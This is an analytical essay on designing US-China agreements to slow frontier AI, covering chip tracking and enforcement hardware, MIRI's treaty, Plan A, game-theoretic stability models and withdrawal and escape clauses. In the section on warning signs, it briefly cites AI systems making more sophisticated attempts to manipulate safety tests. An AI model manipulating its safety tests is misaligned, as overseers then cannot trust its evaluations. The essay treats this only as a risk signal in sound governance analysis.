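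The same proposal leaves others to decide which work to allow and to find undeclared data centers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft posted on LessWrong in 2026, describes a monitoring system that operators could add to existing data centers. A reader objected that both sides would still need chip tracking they trusted. The author agreed and called that problem more political than technical.

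According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), new chips could themselves report how much compute a training run used and how its chips were connected. The connections would help identify frontier training, which needs very fast links between chips.

Chips could also report their location. A chip would respond to a signal from a trusted server, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough response would prove that the chip was nearby. Aarne and Petrie describe a stricter version in which a chip locks itself if it can't confirm that it is close to an approved server.

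One bill before Congress would require tracking of exported chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security may struggle to enforce it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the bureau's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but IAPS thinks this would not fully close the gap. IAPS therefore favors checks that private companies can help carry out.

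Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could also enforce limits. This proposed technology would put a security processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure designed to resist tampering. The processor could certify facts about the chip's work or block work that broke an agreed rule. For instance, it might stop the chip from training a model above a certain size until the model passed safety tests.

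Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that could use this hardware. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only certify what they have done, and states use other means to retaliate against violations. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules. Every member of a small group of major states would have to sign any new rules cryptographically before the chips would accept them. Each version might expire after three months so that nobody could keep using an old one, but a majority of the group could extend it during a disagreement. A state that wanted to leave would have to make new chips without the security processor, which would give the others time to react.

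Shared control is the most binding design. Each chip would need a current operating license, and each bloc of states could disable much of the other's AI compute by withholding licenses. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this power regularly. It would be meant to give a lagging state enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. A state could also use that leverage to extort concessions unrelated to safety.

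### Why an agreement that is easy to quit can be more stable

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare the two kinds of flexHEG agreement. Two rival blocs have agreed to restrain AI development, and keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one bloc defects, the other eventually detects it and races too. The result depends on three quantities:

- U is the value of winning the race.
- D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both blocs.
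- F is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Defecting therefore does not pay if

U × (1 − D) × F < 1.

| Value of winning (U) | Risk of catastrophe (D) | Agreement holds if F is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.37 |

If evenly matched rivals start racing at the same time, F is 0.5. In the last row, the agreement fails even if monitors detect a defection instantly. Aarne and Petrie consider a U of at most 1.5 and a D of at least 10% reasonable, but acknowledge that a government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would have a U between 2 and 10. The agreement's stability therefore depends heavily on how much governments want to dominate.

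If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, the agreement holds whatever F is. By the condition above, this happens when D exceeds 1 − 1/U, which is one third if U is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give the cutoff as 1/U, but that is correct only when U is 2.

The choice of hardware mainly affects F. Under a verification-based agreement, each bloc keeps full use of its chips and can stop restraining itself as soon as it catches the other cheating. The cheater gets only a short head start, so F stays close to 0.5. Under a ruleset-based agreement, a bloc that secretly found a way around the enforcement could race while its rival's chips were still locked.

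If F is 0.55 with verification and 0.8 with enforced rules, U is 1.5, and D is 10%, defecting is worth 0.74 under the verification-based agreement and 1.08 under the ruleset-based one. The verification-based agreement is more stable because both sides can quit quickly, which makes defecting worth less.

Enforced rules would be better if a state could win, or cause a catastrophe, before anyone responded. With nearly instant monitoring, the state would have to do this within hours, which Aarne and Petrie considered implausible in 2025.

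Quick exit also has a drawback, because a verification-based agreement leaves both blocs with large stocks of unrestricted chips and its collapse could start a sudden and very dangerous race. In the model, this extra danger raises D, which helps the agreement last. But the model assumes that the victim always responds to cheating by racing. That makes sense if losing is as bad as a catastrophe, since the victim then has nothing more to lose. In Gan's model, by contrast, a leader that thinks a race would be ruinous may prefer to keep waiting. If a potential cheat expects the other side to wait, that side's ability to quit quickly won't deter it.

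The condition can also show whether a leader would join. With the same U and D, a leader with an 80% chance of winning gets 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from an open race, slightly more than the 1 it gets from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie argue that such a leader might still join, but this requires D to be above about 17% if U is 1.5. If D is lower, the follower would have to compensate the leader. The follower could do so and still be better off than in a race, where its expected payoff is only 0.27.

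This participation problem is worse when exit is quick, because a leader can leave as soon as it is far enough ahead. Enforced rules would bind the leader until it had replaced its chips. Negotiators would therefore have to decide whether cheating or open withdrawal worried them more.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that favors halting the development of superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the treaty's limits in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model.

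| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would prohibit training another model on that scale. It would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

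An Executive Council would govern the treaty. The United States and China would be its first members, and they could add other powerful states later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to chips, because reliable self-monitoring hardware is not ready. The treaty would also ban research that advanced AI toward superintelligence or weakened the monitoring, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban.

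Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would slow AI development and pause it for a time. The project's *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will follow it. Kokotajlo puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

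Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains its hardware controls in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They would move those chips to licensed data centers, called whitesites, where each country's auditors could inspect the other's work. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

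Each country would regulate its own companies, but both would keep to the same limit on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause at about the level of top human experts. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after AI systems have helped researchers learn how to keep it under control.

The missing 1.5% of chips would still be a lot of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which the same forecasters published in 2025, projected a world total of 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. The missing share would be 1.5 million, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Plan A tolerates this because the legal data centers would keep growing, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. MIRI's treaty could tolerate far fewer hidden chips, because 1.5 million H100-equivalents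 would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 minutes if they could work together at the rate assumed above. Stricter limits on legal training therefore require a more complete count of the world's chips.

The plan's scenario gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10% chance of victory and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog replies that China might join the agreement and cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the secret project failed. This is a good objection, since a low chance of victory deters China only if getting caught would hurt it more than the American slowdown helped it.

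### The Safe AI Forum's study

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how the two countries could check each other's promises. The Safe AI Forum published the study, whose 12 authors include Chinese and Western scholars, on November 24, 2026. It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that inspectors can check, but does not propose a treaty with compute limits and a governing council.

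Shih and colleagues divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. An audit would be an example of oversight, a cryptographic certificate an example of proof, and monitoring equipment in a data center an example of infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, which should involve public authorities and industry in both countries.

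This modest approach suits the current state of diplomacy between the United States and China. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that mistrust complicated even the system through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Joint tests could begin before either government accepts a limit on its own AI.

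### How shifts in power would affect each design

The table gives a judgment of how each design would cope with the four changes most likely to undermine a safety rule.

| Design | The leader pulls ahead | The follower or an outsider catches up | Chips matter less | A government's aims change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Leader can stop reporting | Works if it covers every chipmaker | Misses more dangerous work | Either side can quit at once |
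| Training records | Leader can shut out inspectors | Covers only declared sites | Misses work on small clusters | Either side can quit at once |
| Location reports | Seller can still track its chips | Follower's own chips escape | Tracks less of what matters | Seller can drop the requirement |
| Enforced limits | Leader is bound until it replaces its chips | Chips without the security processor escape | States can tighten the rules if all agree | Exit takes time |
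| Shared control | Follower can halt the leader's chips | Outsiders' chips escape | Halting chips does less damage | A hostile new government could misuse its veto |

Shared control of computing hardware is the strongest constraint on a leader that pulls ahead, because the follower's leverage doesn't depend on its own AI. This also means that a leader that expects to pull ahead has little reason to accept shared control.

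Even enforced limits might not constrain a leader for long if it makes its own chips. *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year. If a leader's factories switched back to making unrestricted chips and its total compute grew 2.25-fold over the next year, those chips would provide 56% of its compute by the end. The same growth also makes controls easier to introduce, because new chips with security processors would soon outnumber old ones without them.

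Chinese chip production would limit any design that relied only on American chips. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that China was developing every layer of AI itself, from chips and data centers upward. But Huawei still makes so few chips that American chips would cover most of the world's new compute for now. A lasting agreement would also need inspectors in Chinese factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest dividing the supply chain so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone. That would make the agreement harder to leave, but each bloc would have to depend on its rival.

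Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably reach their level in a couple of years. They propose sanctions and export controls against countries that refuse to join the halt.

Algorithmic progress is a more basic threat to these designs, because it reduces the number of chips needed for a dangerous system. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within MIRI's limit after 16 months. Negotiators would have to cut the limit by about 65% every year to keep the most capable permitted model from improving.

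MIRI would slow this progress by banning some research. Plan A would steer developers toward improvements that need more compute, since those are harder for a small secret project to copy, but it would make AI research public. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict the spread of such knowledge. Another participant replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the method, each could use it without the other noticing. Secrecy would keep the method from smaller groups but would not preserve the agreement between the two governments.

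One contributor to the scenario prefers to restrict chip supply much more heavily while letting algorithmic research continue, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. No experiment supports that range, and faster algorithmic progress would shorten it.

If a government's aims changed, it could end monitoring at any time by ordering its data centers to disconnect the equipment. To limit the damage, Plan A requires that data centers built during the agreement be destroyed if it collapses.

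### Secrecy, sovereignty and trust in the chips

States resist inspections that could expose their secrets, as Coe and Vaynman found with earlier weapons. Confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, may reduce that exposure. A Lawfare article describes a pilot by OpenMined, a privacy technology group, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and argues that the method could work at scale now. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the related argument that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

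The pilot is encouraging, but its participants were not enemies. Aarne and Petrie warn that manufacturers design commercial security for lower stakes and that it would often be too weak for checks between rival states. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government might have an intelligence agency spend years trying to defeat the system.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need major investment in new equipment. Until that equipment is ready, human inspectors can fill some of the gaps, but they see more of what a state wants to hide than the equipment would.

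Foreign control over domestic computing raises a different objection. Another commenter on Plan A found the idea of the American and Chinese governments monitoring all compute at least as frightening as superintelligence. Aarne and Petrie would apply the controls only to specialized AI chips, not personal devices. In a verification-based agreement, operators would also know what they were revealing and could refuse an illegal demand. Shared control offers less protection, because a foreign government could shut down a data center that had broken no rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest always allowing small-scale computing and some approved models, though the technology to do this would be hard to build.

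The country that makes the chips could also hide a weakness in them. To guard against this, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and a chip would run only if both processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 in the batch, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. That could be enough to prevent large-scale cheating, but it would not reliably stop someone from stealing a model, which might take only one compromised device.

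China has another reason to distrust American hardware. Anthropic argues that the United States should use chip controls to stay ahead in AI, so Chinese officials could reasonably see a lock built into American chips as a way to keep China behind.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that better monitoring can't settle this dispute. Washington might reject Plan A because it would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that Plan A explains how governments would observe each other's computing but not how they would make decisions together. For instance, if inspectors found that a Chinese company was close to the capability ceiling, the two governments would still have to agree on whether to raise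 it.

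## Agreement terms that anticipate a shift in power

The United States and China could settle some future disputes in advance by writing the terms into an agreement. Even without knowing who will be ahead in three years, they can decide who may leave, how much notice they must give, what the country that is behind gets in return, and what happens if an outsider catches up.

Negotiators have long written such terms. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of a 2016 book by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, describes a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations. The typical agreement has an end date and a withdrawal clause but no escape clause, which would let a member suspend its duties temporarily without leaving. Over 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

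In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos explains end dates as insurance against later events that change what a state gets from an agreement. A state that expects such changes may otherwise refuse to sign. End dates are more common when the future is more uncertain and when states are more averse to risk, and less common when end dates are burdensome. By that logic, an AI agreement should have an end date.

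### Permission to break a rule for a while

An escape clause lets one member of an agreement temporarily stop complying when compliance becomes unusually difficult. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two identical countries that trade with each other. In each period, an unexpected shock may increase the political pressure on either government to protect its industries. A government can comply, cheat and end the agreement, or use the escape clause, which means accepting a penalty now and complying again in the next period.

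Whether the clause works depends on the size of the penalty. With the payoffs from Gan's model, each party gets 2.5 per period from complying and 1.0 from an open race, a difference of 1.5. If δ is 0.8, the future of the agreement is worth 0.8 × 1.5 / 0.2 = 6 to each party. The table shows what a party does when a shock makes breaking the rule for one period worth an extra 3 or 8, ignoring later shocks.

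| Penalty for using the clause | Extra gain of 3 | Extra gain of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 5 | Complies | Uses the clause |
| 7 | Complies | Leaves for good |

If the penalty is 1, members will use the clause constantly. If it is 7, it exceeds what the agreement is worth, so nobody accepts it and the first large shock ends the agreement.

Trade history fits this account. A GATT member that used the official escape clause had to compensate exporters or face retaliation, and members invoked it only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used the less demanding antidumping rules more than 2,000 times after 1970. When negotiators created the WTO, they made the official clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years of each use.

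The ABM and INF treaties and most of the SALT agreements had no escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over arms control than over trade. Another explanation is that a government can lower a tariff again after a suspension, but it keeps any missiles it built. An AI developer would likewise keep any model it trained during a three-month suspension. An escape clause would therefore be safer for a reporting deadline than for a cap on training.

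An escape clause also helps little when a party's position has changed permanently. In the example, the largest penalty any party would accept for using the clause is 6, because complying beats racing by 1.5 in every later period. For a leader so far ahead that racing is worth as much as complying (R = C), the largest acceptable penalty is zero.

### Slowing down an exit

Most agreements deal with lasting changes through a withdrawal clause that requires notice. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examines 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020), that study found that longer notice periods tend to go with enforcement problems, where members have a reason to cheat. Long notice protects the members who stay, because nobody can leave suddenly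 to take advantage of them.

*Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites a finding from Koremenos's book that agreements facing commitment problems tend to have longer waiting periods, during which nobody can leave. An AI agreement would face commitment problems, so past practice suggests giving it a waiting period and a long notice period for withdrawal.

The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how such terms can outlast a government. Members could not give notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. President Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States was out for only 107 days, though it gave notice again after he returned to office. But staying in was easy because each country sets its own climate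 target. A government that thought a rival was about to overtake it would be less willing to wait.

Some duties can also continue after a country leaves an agreement. Helfer points to investment treaties that protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after either government ends the treaty. An AI agreement could let inspectors stay in data centers for a year after its limits ended, so that each side could see how fast the other was developing AI. This duty would be harder to enforce, because investors can take a government to arbitration, but nobody could easily force a leading AI power to keep admitting inspectors.

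### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke proposes a limit on training compute that would last five years. During that time, a new organization would write the conditions for relaxing the limit. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

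The precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed its members to research on the ozone layer and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Because AI is advancing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, Finke would impose limits immediately and postpone only the decision about when to loosen them.

The members would have to approve the conditions unanimously, which should prevent the organization from setting them too loosely or too strictly. But a leader that wanted to race in year five could veto every proposed condition and refuse the extension. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of members decide if unanimity seems too unlikely, but a leader might not join without a veto.

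Relaxation conditions also can't tighten the limit. If better algorithms make the same amount of compute more dangerous, members need to lower it. A regular review that could tighten or loosen the limit would let them do so. The members of the Montreal Protocol have tightened their limits as the science improved.

Finke bases the notice period on how long it takes to build a data center, because members need time to respond when an outsider with enough chips to catch up starts building one. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale center would take 12 months to build, but the fastest frontier facility so far took about four. Members that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time such a facility opened. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

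A four-month notice period for withdrawal is at the 28th percentile of those Koremenos and Nau studied, so most of the agreements in their study require longer notice. Such a short period is surprising for a rule that members would have strong reasons to break. A member threatened by an outsider needs to leave quickly, while a member that fears betrayal by another member wants withdrawal to be slow.

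Gan's response windows show when a four-month notice period might be dangerous. The follower could give notice and secretly start training at once, while the leader waits out the four months. If the follower instead obeys the limit until the notice expires, both sides can restart on the same day, so neither gets a head start.

| When the follower gives notice | Months it needs to catch up | Months left when the notice expires |
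|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.00 | 8.00 |
| Month 12 | 8.61 | 4.61 |
| Month 24 | 5.74 | 1.74 |

In the last case, a leader that needed two months to restart would be too late. If the trend in Gan's example continued, from about month 33, well within Finke's five years, the follower could catch up before the notice expired. Longer notice would make this worse, because the leader would have to wait longer. A better remedy would be to release the other members as soon as inspectors found that the leaver had started early.

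### Easy exit or no exit

Making an agreement easy to leave can make it more likely to collapse. As with hardware agreements that members can quit quickly, a member that pulls ahead can leave, and each member may prepare to race because it expects the others to leave.

The usual objection to banning withdrawal is that states won't join an agreement they can't leave. Before the EU's 2004 enlargement, for example, the incoming members campaigned for an exit clause as a safeguard against policies they might later oppose. A ban on leaving can also encourage secret cheating, since a member that no longer wants to follow the rules can't lawfully leave.

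*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents a model that supports part of each argument. In the model, states should cooperate less deeply at first if exit is possible, but an agreement that rules out exit completely is never the best choice.

States may even prefer some obstacles to leaving. Peacock and colleagues examined 619 environmental agreements, mainly from 2004 to 2014, and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. Few agreements had such periods, and states also favored withdrawal clauses like those they had signed before, so habit explains some of their choices. Still, the result is evidence that not every obstacle to exit deters states from joining.

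An exit may also be temporary. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* observes that many regional powers return to organizations they quit, with little changed, because an imperfect organization turns out to be better than none. This is less reassuring for AI, because a leader that came back after a year would still have the models it had built in the meantime.

### Sharing the benefits of AI

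Salib and his coauthor, Simon Goldstein, argue that China won't accept a deal to pace AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place. Other evidence supports this. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the writer recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had needed more than a decade to build toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reported that Chinese experts saw American calls for a slowdown, and American opposition to one, as two ways of containing China. Global Times is state media, but American negotiators should expect to hear the same suspicion in private.

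The leader could respond by offering the follower a share of AI's benefits, such as revenue, chips or access to models. The follower would then have to believe that the leader would keep sharing them.

Suppose the leader pays b per period, and the follower can cost the leader h per period by ending its own cooperation. If the leader stops paying, it saves b now and in every later period, but loses h from the next period on. So it keeps paying only if

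b ≤ δh.

If δ is 0.9 and the loss the follower can impose on the leader, h, is 1, the leader can credibly promise up to 0.9 per period. If the leader pulls so far ahead that h falls to 0.2, it can credibly promise at most 0.18. The most the leader can credibly promise therefore shrinks as the gap widens, which is when the follower most needs the promise.

Paying in advance avoids this problem, because the leader can't take back money it has already handed over. But advance payment in chips could help the follower catch up, and the follower might take the chips and then cheat. Installments are a compromise. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a strategy of selling China limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips and using each shipment as leverage. A pacing agreement could tie each shipment to a successful inspection. This would reward China month by month for complying, but it would not guarantee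 any shipments after the United States stopped needing China's cooperation.

### Using trade as a threat

Salib and Goldstein want the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to win a deal in which both countries pace their development. Chips and chipmaking machines are the obvious goods to restrict. The threat would work like Keohane's ties between agreements, by making racing less attractive.

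China would have to believe that the United States would carry out the threat and that it would lift the restrictions if China complied. The recent record makes both hard to believe. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption was already reshaping American chip controls. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* adds that China controls roughly 70% of the world's rare earth supply and can retaliate, and that supply chains shifted to avoid earlier American tariffs.

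Bargaining with export controls can also weaken them. According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, allies have less reason to cooperate if Washington might trade the controls away, and companies will keep up their Chinese business in the hope of looser rules. The United States has still not chosen between bargaining and strict enforcement. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, considers a middle path more likely than either.

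China's ability to retaliate could help an agreement last, though. China could lower the American R by withholding rare earths, no matter how far behind its own AI was. If an agreement covered both chips and rare earths, each country would have something to withhold from the other. But any serious trade dispute could then interrupt the AI agreement too.

### Warning signs and brakes

A rule can also bind members only while others are bound. When Japan stayed out of the 1936 naval treaty, the members raised their battleship limit. Similarly, some AI companies' safety policies let them loosen their safeguards if a rival is less careful. Such a condition protects members from being the only ones to hold back, but it also lets a single reckless outsider release everyone from the rule.

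In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the United States and China need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. Wagman proposes that they choose warning signs in advance, such as rapid growth in the AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing use. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause before any system reached it.

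Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect and wants to make cheating risky and expensive enough that both sides prefer to comply. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also argues that pacing requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

The leader will usually reach a warning sign first, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader with a large lead refuses to stop alone. Requiring both to stop would keep the follower in second place, so the agreement might need to include payments to the follower.

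Warning signs based on capabilities would remain useful if chips came to matter less, but they are harder to check than a compute cap. Finke notes that nobody has yet defined capability levels that developers couldn't game. Warning signs are easy to accept in advance because they restrict nobody until someone reaches them. However, Anthropic and the EU both revised rules shortly before the rules became burdensome, and governments might do the same as a warning sign approached. A long notice period for changing the signs would make such late revisions harder.

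### When to sign

Negotiators may find it easier to agree before anyone knows who will benefit most. Rosendorff and Milner compare this situation to the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. This is a reason to sign an AI agreement before the leader knows how far ahead it will be.

Signing an agreement before anyone knows who will lead is useful only if the leader would later lose enough by leaving it. Suppose two developers each have an even chance of pulling far ahead. Racing will then be worth 3.5 to the leader and 0.5 to the other, while complying will be worth 2.5 to each. Before they know who will lead, each expects an average of 2.0 from racing, less than the 2.5 from complying, so both sign. Once one is ahead, it would rather race. If it loses nothing by leaving, it leaves, and the expected payoff from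 signing falls to 2.0, the same as with no agreement. If it would lose more than 1 by leaving, it stays and both get 2.5.

The United States and China know who leads today, but not whether the lead will last or prove decisive. Even the leader's supply of compute is uncertain. Local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, amid growing resistance to data centers, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026).

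Waiting would give governments time to learn more about the risks. Finke expects views on those risks to converge as the dangers become clearer, and greater fear of an accident would lower R for both sides. But by then the leader could be much further ahead and have less reason to accept a limit.

Trying to settle everything early can cause delay too. James Fearon, whose work Rosendorff and Milner discuss, found that states bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last, because the terms will bind them for longer. A short first agreement, or one with an escape clause, lowers the stakes of the initial bargain. But it also means the next negotiation comes sooner, and one side may be much stronger by then.

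The table gives a judgment of which changes each term would help with and which it would make harder to handle.

| Term | Helps when | Makes it worse when | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | A government's aims change briefly | The follower is close enough to overtake during an escape | GATT |
| Fixed term and renewal | Chips matter less and members need new limits | The leader is far ahead and can let the rule expire | New START |
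| Waiting period and long notice | A government's aims change, or the leader pulls ahead | An outsider catches up | Paris Agreement |
| Short notice | An outsider catches up | The leader pulls ahead and wants to leave | NPT, with three months |
| Sharing benefits | The leader pulls ahead but still needs the follower | Shared chips help the follower catch up | Montreal Protocol's fund |
| Trade threats | The follower catches up and is tempted to race | A government's aims change in a trade dispute | Montreal Protocol's trade limits |
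| Release if others are not bound | An outsider catches up | An outsider's recklessness ends everyone's restraint | 1936 naval treaty |
| Warning signs and brakes | Chips matter less | The leader is far ahead and has to brake alone | AI companies' safety policies |
| Early signing | The leader pulls ahead, if leaving is expensive | Chips matter less and the terms are out of date | Vienna Convention of 1985 |
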